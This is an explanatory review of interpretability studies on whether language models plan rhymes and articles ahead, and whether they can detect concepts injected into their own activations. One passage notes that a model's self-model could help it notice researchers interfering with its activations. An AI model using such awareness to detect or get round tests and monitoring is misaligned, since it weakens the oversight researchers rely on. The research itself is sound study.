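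Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added vector, which at $\alpha = 0.5$ is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. One edited line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50%. Some of the other completions were incoherent, such as one that ended with a mouse "in a house of a cat". They offer three possible reasons for the failures. The plan may matter most at a different layer from the one the NLA reads, it may be spread over several tokens, or the NLA may rebuild it imperfectly.

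A further test gives some support to the first reason. The researchers replaced the newline activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This changed nothing on Opus 4.6. On Haiku, it consistently produced "mouse" when they used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. Nobody had located the plan in Opus 4.6 this way, so the researchers may have been working at the wrong layer. But Opus 4.6 might also spread its plan over more tokens than Haiku does, and this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

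The Opus result is good evidence of forward planning and weaker evidence of backward planning. A mouse fits the phrase "His hunger was like a" as well as a rabbit does, so the line could stay almost the same up to the last two words. The edit also swapped carrots for cheese, so it may have changed the topic as well as the planned word. Without steering, Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with exactly the line Haiku had written. Anthropic had published that line in March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training. A memorised ending could still be present at the newline, but we would learn less from it about how the model comes up with a new rhyme.

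### What this leaves open about size

Both models are commercial systems from one company, which has not published their sizes, and neither study looked for the rhyme mechanism in a smaller model. Lindsey and colleagues did compare Haiku with a smaller model when they studied features shared between languages, and found that the proportion shared was more than twice as high in Haiku. The experiments therefore show that Haiku can plan a rhyme and write towards it, but not that a model has to be as large as Haiku to do so.

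Lindsey and colleagues leave open how planning emerges as models grow and whether it appears abruptly. They also ask how a model would represent a plan more complex than a single word. Claude Haiku seems to keep a few candidate words active at once, which works for the end of a line of verse, but a fixed set of word features could hardly cover every plan with several parts.

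## Whether smaller models also plan ahead

Open models come in families of several sizes, and in 2026 researchers used these families to look for planning in models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

Studies of whether smaller models plan ahead seem to reach conflicting conclusions. Maar and colleagues call planning a universal mechanism that is present from 1 billion parameters upwards. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that it emerges with scale and is still rudimentary at 14 billion. Ma and Rui found a planning site at the line break in only one of 14 models, and it was not the largest. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) reported a planning site in two models with about 1 and 2 billion parameters, but later added a correction stating that the site was not at the line break, where Haiku's is. The studies used different models and different tests, and the tests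 can give different results for the same model.

### One couplet, four tests

In the couplet from the Claude experiments, the first line ends with "grab it" and the second is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A small model might write the same second line without planning. Its activations would contain nothing about the ending until it reached "starving". It would then attend back to "it" and pick a word that rhymes and makes sense.

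Maar and colleagues would steer the activation on "it" to resemble that of a word with a different rhyme, such as "bite". At the end of its line, the imagined model would attend back to the new sound and write a word like "knight". They would count this as forward planning, even though the model chose its ending at the last moment. Their test for backward planning is harder to pass. They delete the first line and the final word, then have the model complete what remains, "His hunger was like a starving". The imagined model would be unlikely to choose a word that rhymes with "it", so it would fail.

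Hanna and Ameisen would amplify features for the new sound at the end of the first line, then check whether the new second line led up to the new rhyme any better than the old one did. They too would probably find forward planning without backward planning.

Ma and Rui would keep "it" unchanged and replace the activation at the newline with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Because the imagined model takes its rhyme from "it", its ending would stay the same, and they would report no planning site.

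In Jacopin's design, the prompt would end at "starving", and Jacopin would push the model towards "green" at each token in turn. The push would work at "starving" because Jacopin measures the next word, so it could work there even on a model that never plans.

A second hypothetical model could also store the rhyme at "it" but use the rhyme to choose every word of the second line, writing "like a" because that leads to "rabbit". This model does plan, and it should pass both of Maar and colleagues' tests, but Ma and Rui would still find nothing at the newline. So a model can plan without a planning site at the newline, and a model whose rhyme changes when "it" changes may not be planning.

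| Study | Open models | What the researchers change | What they look for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, 1B to 32B | The last word or newline of the first line, or the end of a question | A new rhyme or answer, and earlier words that lead up to it | Found in all, more strongly in larger models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Features for a coming word or rhyme | The same two effects | Reliable "an" only at 14B; little backward planning in couplets |
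| Ma and Rui | 14 models from Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, 0.6B to 70B | The newline, compared with the last word | A new rhyme | Newline matters only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Each token of a poem that stops just before the rhyme | A single token where the change works | Works only just before the rhyme |

### Changing the rhyme word works in every model

Maar and colleagues wanted a method simple enough to use on many models, so they did without transcoders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light". For each pair of families, the researchers averaged a model's activations at one token over 85 lines from each family, and used the difference as a steering direction:

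$$\mathbf{s} = 1.5\,(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{new rhyme}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{old rhyme}})$$

They added this direction at a single token in the remaining 20 lines and sampled 50 completions of each. When they steered on the last word of the line, every model except the few worst at rhyming produced the new rhyme about as often as it normally produced a correct one. For example, Gemma 2 9B continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards the "light" family, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

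A new final word is weak evidence of planning, as the imagined model shows. The completion test is better evidence because it removes the first line, so only the words of the second line can indicate the rhyme. For example, a model given "And stood for years, enduring every" should write "trick" more often than after an unrelated line. For all 23 models, the right rhyme followed the lines more often than chance. The new rhyme followed lines written under steering about as often as the expected rhyme followed ordinary lines.

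This shows that the words before the rhyme help to set it up, but this preparation may span only a few words. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry information about the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they mostly affect the output near the end of the second line. In four couplets, copying only these heads' steered activations into an unsteered run recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next token. A model could write most of a line without preparing for the rhyme, start preparing only in the last three or four words, and still pass the completion test.

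Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, raises a different problem. The steering directions were about ten times longer in some models than in others, so multiplying them all by 1.5 doesn't steer every model equally strongly. When Jacopin repeated the method on three of the models, the rate of rhyming in Llama 3.2 3B fell from 60% to 30%. In Gemma 2 2B, with a multiplier of 1 instead of 1.5, the rate rose by 20 percentage points. But Jacopin used a layer at a fixed depth, whereas Maar and colleagues chose the layer and token that worked best for each model. The objection therefore affects comparisons of how strongly the models respond more than the finding that they all respond.

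### Few models use the line break

Claude Haiku holds its plan at the newline, before writing any of the second line. Ma and Rui tested whether open models do the same. They first trained probes to predict the final word of a couplet from a single activation. They then compared a probe at the newline with one at the next token. The newline probe should do better if the newline has a special role. Its advantage in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters, but clear in the largest model of each family.

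The patching experiment used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". Each test ran the model on one line with a single activation replaced by the matching one from the other line. The result was measured by how often the couplet took the other line's rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the last word's activation worked well in the early layers and then stopped working around layer 30, while replacing the newline's activation began to work. At layer 33, replacing the newline's activation changed the rhyme in 63% of completions. By that depth, the model has moved the rhyme information from the last word to the newline and reads it from there.

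Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the newline, three of them attend almost entirely to the last word of the line. When the researchers changed only the information that these heads carried from the last word to the newline, the rhyme changed in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect. Changing any one head alone also had no effect, so testing heads one at a time would have missed the mechanism.

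In the 13 other models, the newline made almost no difference, even when the researchers replaced its activations at every layer at once. This produced the other rhyme in 2% of completions in Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 75% for the last word, and in 1% in Qwen-3-32B, compared with 76%. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B, so size alone does not produce a planning site at the newline. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline also worked in Gemma 2 9B, a model that Ma and Rui did not test and that is about an eighth of the size of the Llama model.

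The patching results rest on only five pairs of lines, with 20 completions for each. In Gemma-3-27B, the success rate at layer 33 varied from 40% to 90% between pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 48% to 78%. The evidence that Gemma-3-27B uses the newline is stronger than the evidence for the 63% average. When Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering, using ten rhyme sounds and many more lines, steering at the newline worked 85% to 95% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and had no clear effect in Qwen-3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Maar and colleagues also found that Gemma-3-27B uses the newline, with different couplets. The small sample matters more for the models that Ma and Rui did not check with steering, since one of them might use the newline on kinds of lines that the five pairs don't include.

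The listed prompts also supply the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". The experiment therefore shows where Gemma-3-27B gets its rhyme, but not how much the model shapes the line to fit that rhyme.

Even the two Gemma models that use the newline seem to represent less specific information there than Haiku does. Haiku has features at the newline for the words "rabbit" and "habit" as well as for their shared sound. Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma at the newline towards either "night" or "light". Because these words rhyme, the steering could only work if the model represented the particular word there. On the one prompt they report, the probability of the chosen word moved by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Changing the rhyme sound worked better. These models may have only a partial version of Haiku's plan, although planning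 for single words could well get stronger in larger models.

### What the smallest models do at the line break

Jacopin's *Prolepsis* paper uses the word in its title for a model's early commitment to an answer that it never corrects. Jacopin gave Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B four-line poems that stopped just before the last rhyme. At each token in turn, Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for another word. In one poem, the probability that Gemma would write "around" stayed near 0.00000005 wherever Jacopin intervened, except at the final token, where it jumped to 0.457. Jacopin first presented this as a replication of Haiku's planning site, but explains in the July 2026 revision that only the shape of the result is similar and that the same intervention at the newline has no effect.

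The follow-up study gives a reason to expect the jump at the final token even without planning. Random features also usually had their largest effect when injected there, each raising the probability of the word it most strongly promotes more than it did at any other position. The rhyme features had far larger effects than random ones in Gemma and Llama, but the location of the jump is no evidence of a plan, because a feature injected at the final token affects the next word most directly.

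Jacopin then gave the models a whole line to write and steered them at the newline before it. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 completions but had no lasting effect on the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out.", which still ends with the poem's own rhyme. Haiku, given "green" at the same place, wrote a line that ended in "green".

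This test could still fail because of a poor choice of features. In Qwen-3 0.6B, swapping one injected feature for another raised the word's probability to about 34,000 times its starting value instead of 3.5 times, although it stayed below 1%. Jacopin therefore also used patching, which needs no features. Replacing the newline's activation in Gemma 2 2B at every layer with one from a poem with a different rhyme produced that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The two activations differed, so the newline held some information about the rhyme word, but the model did not use it to choose the ending. Ma and Rui also found, in much larger models, information that a probe could read but the model did not use.

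Only Gemma rhymed well enough for the patching test. The other small models rhyme so rarely on ordinary prompts that researchers can hardly tell whether they plan. A failure to rhyme may only mean that a model has not learned how words sound.

### Choosing "an" for a word not yet written

Hanna and Ameisen used an easier task that requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that will write "accountant" has to write "an" first. They tested the Qwen-3 models on 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which needed "an". All the models did well when the answer was "a", the more common article. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never chose "an", while those with 4 and 8 billion sometimes did. Of the models whose features the researchers studied, only the one with 14 billion parameters got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

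The small models can work out the answer but don't use it to choose the word that comes before it. In a similar task, a model reads that there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, and has to continue "Now there" with "is 1". Small models wrote "are" and then gave the correct number, as in "there are 1 dog". The 8-billion-parameter model did this task perfectly, although it was unreliable on "an". On a Spanish version with "el" and "la", even the largest models used "la" correctly less than 60% of the time. The size at which Qwen-3 starts to plan therefore depends on the task.

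In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activate features for saying "an". When the researchers set the "accountant" features to zero, "an" became less likely. To test whether the "accountant" features raise the score for "an" directly, they amplified these features while holding all later features fixed. Most of the effect disappeared, so the model does seem to go through the features for saying "an".

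The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models have part of this mechanism but often don't activate enough features for the coming word. The two smallest models have hardly any such features, while the 14-billion-parameter model has many even when it gets the article wrong. Hanna and Ameisen call the mid-sized models' mechanisms "nascent", and they would have been missed by a study that looked only at the models' answers.

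Maar and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found planning for "a" and "an" in all 23 of their models. They asked questions with answers such as "an elephant" or "a whale", and steered each model from one answer towards the other at the end of the question. The proportion of "a" and "an" shifted in the expected direction in every model. But this test is easier to pass, because they picked questions that small models could answer, showed an example of each article in the prompt, and looked for a shift in frequency rather than correct answers without help. A small model might link "elephant" to "an" too weakly to overcome its usual preference for "a", but still respond to strong steering.

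Their steering direction may also contain more than the planned answer, because it captures every average difference between the two sets of questions. A model that is about to write "an" may already represent "an" at the end of the question, so steering could change the article directly rather than by changing the planned noun. Maar and colleagues addressed a similar problem in a small experiment with "is" and "are" on Gemma-3-27B. For a question about lost keys with the answer "3", steering made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they instead put "is" into the prompt, the model never wrote "1". The steering had therefore changed the number as well as the verb, at least in that model.

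### How much of the line the plan shapes

Qwen-3 models can also rhyme, though not very reliably. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% with a full rhyme. The attribution graphs for its successes show a different method from Haiku's. They show little sign of the rhyme while the model writes most of the second line. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyme sound forward just in time for the last word.

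The researchers confirmed parts of this by intervening on the models' features. When they prematurely amplified the features for an approaching line ending, the models rhymed more than two words early. Suppressing the same features made most of the models fail to rhyme in over 80% of the couplets they had previously completed correctly.

To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for another. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The other words in the second line changed too. But when the researchers removed the last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme again, it produced that rhyme about equally often from the changed line and the original one. The changed words had not made the new rhyme more likely, so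 there was little sign of backward planning.

Maar and colleagues did find backward planning in couplets, and the difference may come from what the model can see during the test. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line in the prompt and keep steering, so the model can retrieve the new sound just before it rhymes, whatever the second line says. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, which makes even slight preparation detectable. The model family also matters. In Maar and colleagues' tests, instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B rhymed slightly better than instruction-tuned Qwen-3 8B, so results from Qwen-3 may understate what other models of the same size can do.

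Hanna and Ameisen also found signs of planning over a few words. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", became active before the model wrote "in the night". When they used these features to steer models on fragments of children's stories, one story changed from a girl who started to follow a cat to a girl who "saw a cat in the night". Larger models more often adapted the words before the chosen word, but only about 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs did this while also containing the chosen word and making sense. Such short-range planning would fit the results of both studies.

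### Why planning might appear only in larger models

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn. A model has to represent the coming word and needs a separate mechanism for each way of preparing for it, since choosing an article has little in common with building up to a rhyme. Training favours whatever reduces prediction errors most, so a small model may use its limited capacity on simpler improvements first. This explanation fits the findings that different tasks become possible at different sizes and that mid-sized models have incomplete mechanisms, but none of the four studies tested it directly. Researchers could do so by training models of one size on texts that differ in how often planning helps, and checking whether models learn to plan sooner when it helps more often.

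Hanna and Ameisen's next suggestion draws on a 2024 argument by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan about teacher forcing. During its initial training, a model predicts each token of an existing text from the real tokens before it. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it is penalised for that one token, but its next prediction is still based on the real "an". The model never has to continue from its own mistake, so training does less to encourage planning. This might explain why planning is weak in general, but it can't by itself explain why larger models plan more, because they are trained with teacher forcing too.

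Models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs have to continue from their mistakes, so Hanna and Ameisen expect this kind of training to encourage planning. The closest evidence comes from comparing base models, which have had only the initial training, with versions trained further to follow instructions. Maar and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned versions generally scored higher on their rhyme-planning measures. In Qwen-3, the base versions were slightly better at choosing "an", while the instruction-tuned versions were much better at choosing "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this difference to the training data, since instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics. Neither study separated the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the models' other training.

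Jacopin proposes that the number of layers matters more than the number of parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, candidate rhyme words appeared in the middle layers and persisted to the output. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16, they appeared and then faded. But the two models also differ in training data and design, and Jacopin now presents the idea only as a hypothesis. More layers are clearly not enough to produce a planning site at the newline, because Llama-3.1-70B lacks one despite having 80 layers, compared with 62 in Gemma-3-27B.

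The two open models known to use the newline are both Gemma models, and Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training sets Gemma-3-27B apart. Gemma-3 differs from Qwen-3 and Llama-3 in treating a comma and a line break as two tokens instead of one. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also split them, and they still take the rhyme from the last word.

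## Whether larger models know more about their own internal states

A self-model, in a narrow sense, is structure inside a model that represents the model's own states or knowledge, such as whether it knows the answer to a question or whether its activations are unusual. Safety researchers have mixed feelings about self-models. A model that could report its states accurately would be easier to check, but the same ability might help it notice when someone has interfered with its activations.

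A model's fluent talk about itself is poor evidence that it has a self-model. Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce convincing descriptions without drawing on their own internal states. They can also get basic facts about themselves wrong. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that normally tells them. They correctly identified their family, but not their version or tier. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own score on an index of general ability. Letting models search the web and test themselves with code barely changed their answers. These quick experiments tested facts a model could learn from outside sources, so they don't show what it can detect in its own activations.

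### Recognising a familiar name

Some models represent whether they know about a person. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered correctly. When they asked the same question about "Michael Batkin", a made-up name, it declined to guess. The attribution graphs suggested that the model declines by default, because features that promote "can't answer" stay active unless features for a familiar name suppress them. When the researchers activated the familiar-name features on the Batkin question, the model invented a sport.

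These features fit the narrow definition because they track whether the model knows about someone, whoever that person is. They can also misfire. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it recognised his name but gave a paper he had not written. Lindsey (2025) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that this mechanism seems to be separate from the ones that retrieve facts about the person. Haiku can therefore judge whether it knows someone without examining what it has retrieved.

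Smaller models also have some knowledge of which entities they recognize, so this form of self-knowledge did not first appear in frontier models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and found features that distinguish familiar athletes, films, cities and songs from unfamiliar ones. Although the autoencoders were trained on base models, steering with these features made a chat version refuse questions it could answer, or invent facts about names it didn't know.

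### How concept injection works

A model can recognise a name without detecting anything about its own activations. To test whether a model can detect its own internal states, researchers need to know what its activations contain so they can compare that with the model's report. Lindsey's method, concept injection, puts a known concept into the activations.

To find a direction for bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then started a new conversation, which told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations. It ended by asking whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. From just before this question until the end of the answer, Lindsey added the bread direction to the activations at one layer:

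$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{bread}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{bread}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{other words}}, \qquad \mathbf{h} \;\to\; \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{bread}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's activation and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection.

The yes-or-no question matters because steering alone can make a model name the injected concept correctly. If an injection pushes a model to say "love" and someone asks what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" without representing anything about its own state. An injection of "love" doesn't directly promote the word "yes", so a model that answers "yes" must have done some further processing. Lindsey therefore counted an answer as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

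Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence. A full demonstration would have to identify a representation of the internal state itself, something like "a thought about bread" rather than just "bread", and these experiments do not identify one.

### How often Claude noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In Opus 4.1 that layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the released Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials, which puts the true false-alarm rate below about 3%. The 20% figure is less precise because it comes from 50 words, and ten successes in 50 would be compatible with a true rate from 11% to 33%. Choosing the best of many settings also tends to inflate the result a little.

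A model injected with the concept "bread" might claim to detect a thought only because the claim lets it talk about bread. Lindsey tested this by inviting Opus 4.1 to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials. Other parts of its answers, such as remarks that a thought felt "overly intense", are less trustworthy because nobody can verify them. In the 2026 version of the paper, Lindsey adds that failures are the norm and that the mechanisms may be shallow and narrow.

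Lindsey compared nine released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1. The two most capable, Opus 4 and 4.1, did best, but among the other seven, more capable models were not clearly better. Lindsey also tested unreleased variants trained to avoid refusals. Some raised many false alarms, while others, including those of Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3, correctly reported injections significantly more often. The base models Lindsey tested often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there, and none did better than chance overall. The models differ in so many ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

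Another experiment tested whether models refer to their earlier activations without being told to introspect. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting "bread" only at the later question did not have this effect. The model's judgment therefore depended partly on what its activations had contained before the word appeared.

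This effect was also strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. In Opus 4.1, though, it peaked with injections slightly over halfway through the model, and injections at the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts had no effect. Lindsey concludes that the tasks use different mechanisms. If so, "introspection" may be a collection of narrow abilities, and a larger model could gain one without the others.

### Noticing an injection without knowing its content

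Naming the right concept may be weaker evidence of introspection than detecting an injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of coherent answers and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, though there were fewer of these trials. Both models named the right concept much less often than they reported an injection, in at most 14% of answers for Qwen and 13% for Llama.

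When Qwen claimed to detect a specific thought but misidentified it, it said "apple" about 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

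Lederman and Mahowald found other signs that detecting an injection is separate from naming the injected concept. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it still detected injections about as often, but at middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less. Correct names also came later in its answers than wrong ones. Both results make sense if the model detects something unusual, starts with a default guess, and names the right concept only when continued injection steers it toward that concept.

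*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes a circuit that could detect injected concepts in Gemma-3-27B. Features in the layers soon after the injection, which the researchers call evidence carriers, become more active as the disturbance grows. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers all suppress a common set of later features, called gates, which make the model say "no" by default. When the gates are suppressed, the model can say "yes". Largely separate components in later layers name the concept. Haiku's circuit for familiar names is similar in that it also gives a negative answer by default until other features suppress it.

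The researchers also tested whether Gemma detected some concepts only because they point in a direction that favours answering "yes". They found the single direction that best separated the concepts Gemma usually detected from those it usually missed. For the usually detected concepts, replacing the component along this direction with one from a missed concept lowered detection from 66% to 39%. Replacing everything except that component lowered it to 44%, so the direction carried only part of the signal.

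They then took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected and injected the difference between them and, separately, its opposite. If detection depended on a single direction, one injection should make the model favour "yes" and the other "no". In 23% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times. A single direction can't explain that, but a mechanism that responds to several kinds of unusual activation can.

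It is harder to show that such a mechanism concerns the model's own state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test must prevent the model from passing by using clues in its input, and must distinguish a representation of the model's own state from the ordinary representations it uses for the task. They found that models could not reliably tell an injection from a manipulation of their input, which suggests that the models detect anomalies in general. A mechanism that responds equally to a strange prompt and a strange activation would be at best a weak self-model.

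In some experiments, models learn from examples to predict labels based on their own activations. In a re-examination of these experiments, classifiers given only the input matched the models' predictions. The models might therefore have been using the meaning of the text without consulting their activations.

Some other results are harder to explain as a general response to oddity. Before asking about injected thoughts, Lederman and Mahowald made the model appear to reply "Bread." where it would normally have said "Ok." Without an injection, this visible anomaly caused no false alarms. In one of Lindsey's experiments, the Claude models could often either copy a sentence correctly or name an unrelated word injected over it, depending on which Lindsey asked for, so they could at least distinguish the two kinds of information. But one odd word is a mild disturbance, and the second test told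 the model which kind of information to report, so neither result shows that a model can tell where an unexpected disturbance came from.

### Whether an injection only weakens the "no"

*Introspection or entropy?* re-examines these experiments in open models and considers an explanation that involves no introspection. Entropy here means the model's uncertainty about its next token. A model normally answers "no" very confidently when asked about injected thoughts, so anything that raises its uncertainty will make "yes" more likely.

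Suppose the model's score for "no" is 5 units above its score for "yes", and ignore all other answers. The probability of "yes" is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{5}} \approx 0.7\%.$$

If an injection halves the gap, the probability of "Yes" rises to about 7.6%, 11 times what it was without the injection, even though the model has no information about its own state. The absence of false alarms doesn't rule this out, because the gap shrinks only when there is an injection.

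Researchers can test the entropy explanation by injecting the same concepts while asking other questions whose answer is normally "no". Lindsey did this with Claude and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald compared the models' scores for "yes" and "no" and found that, on ordinary questions of this kind, an injection made "yes" less likely relative to "no". Both results count against the simplest form of the explanation in these models.

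The explanation fits the results better when the control questions resemble the original one. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injected thought. At many layers, Qwen answered yes about as often as when they asked whether it had received one itself. Even at a setting where the two rates differed, 29% of its coherent answers affirmed that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Yes answers about its own injections were more common than any of these, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a real effect remains at layers where the two rates differ. An earlier version of their paper interpreted the question about another model differently, and they now call that analysis incomplete.

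This would mean that much of Qwen's raw detection rate comes from a tendency to say yes to questions about strange experiences. Claude may have some of this tendency too. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. Only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injection.

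*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reports that a general shift towards "yes" seems to explain all of Llama 3.1 8B's success on yes-or-no detection. Under Lindsey's original procedure, the model named the injected concept about 20% of the time, the same as Opus. But its performance collapsed on closely related versions of the task, although it could often judge how strong an injection was.

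The results also depend on details of the procedure. In an independent attempt on Llama 3.1 405B, no answer met Lindsey's full criteria in 400 trials with an injection, in contrast to Lederman and Mahowald's results. That attempt used only two concepts and a compressed copy of the model, and it required the model to detect the injection immediately and name the concept correctly in the same answer. The strict criteria explain some of the difference. The rest could come from the compression, the choice of concepts or the strength of the injections, but nobody has yet separated their effects.

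### Repeating the experiments across many models

The broadest attempt to sort out the disagreement is *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), published in December 2026 by Eleos AI Research, which studies the welfare of AI systems. Shiller repeated existing versions of the injection experiment on a wide range of models. He also examined how models' trained habit of denying mental states affects their accuracy, and how much of the evidence can be explained without introspection.

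Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that the alternative explanations can account for much of what looks like introspection. This does not settle the matter, but Shiller thinks it generally undermines the case for introspection. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are the leading companies' models, which outsiders can't test in this way.

The conclusion therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Shiller starts from the view that nobody should expect current training to naturally produce introspection. If open models can give similar answers without introspecting, then Claude's answers are weak evidence that Claude introspects. The researchers who can inspect Claude have the burden of showing that it does.

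This seems right about the detection rate. Work on open models shows that other processes can produce rates comparable to Lindsey's 20%, which makes that figure less impressive. It doesn't follow that those processes produced the rate in Claude. Lindsey's check with unrelated questions came out well, and the experiment with prefilled responses doesn't depend on asking the model about injected thoughts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, have since used a different method to argue that models keep some of their representations available for report.

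Someone who thinks training is likely to produce introspection could reject Shiller's starting point, but would still need to explain why Qwen answers yes about the cow. Anthropic could narrow the dispute considerably by running the closest controls on its largest models and publishing how often they answer yes to each. The most useful controls would be the question about another model and the manipulations of the input. Testing newer models would also help, since Lindsey's experiments predate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

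### Size, training and readiness to report

A single model's ability to detect its own internal states can vary greatly. If larger models simply knew more about their internal states, detection should improve with size and change little otherwise.

| Model and condition | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports one when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | about 20%, counting only correct names | 0 of 100 trials |
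| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% to 32%, depending on layer | 0 of 50 trials |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% to 54%, depending on layer | 0 of 30 trials |
| Gemma-3-27B, base version | 40% to 42% | 42% |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | 11% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned, refusal direction removed | 64% | 7% |
| Qwen 32B, plain question | 0.3% | very rarely |
| Qwen 32B, after reading about introspection | 39% | 0.6 percentage points more often |

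The studies used different strengths, prompts and scoring rules, so the rows for different models are only roughly comparable. The comparisons within Gemma-3-27B and within Qwen 32B are more informative.

Training beyond the base model seems necessary for the ability in its usual form. The base version of Gemma-3-27B reports an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there is one. Macar and colleagues traced the change in another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released copies from successive stages of training. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, it reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. After DPO, the model reported an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one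 than when there wasn't.

They then repeated parts of this training to find out which mattered. Training the version that had learned by imitation on pairs of answers gave an advantage of 14.4 points. Training the model to imitate only the better answers left it worse than chance, at −13.5 points. Shuffling the pairs removed almost all of the benefit. Every domain of the training data worked on its own to some extent, so the subject of the answers made little difference. A model can therefore acquire this ability without getting larger, from training unrelated to injected thoughts. Macar and colleagues do not find the circuit of carriers and gates in base models, which suggests that training on comparisons builds it.

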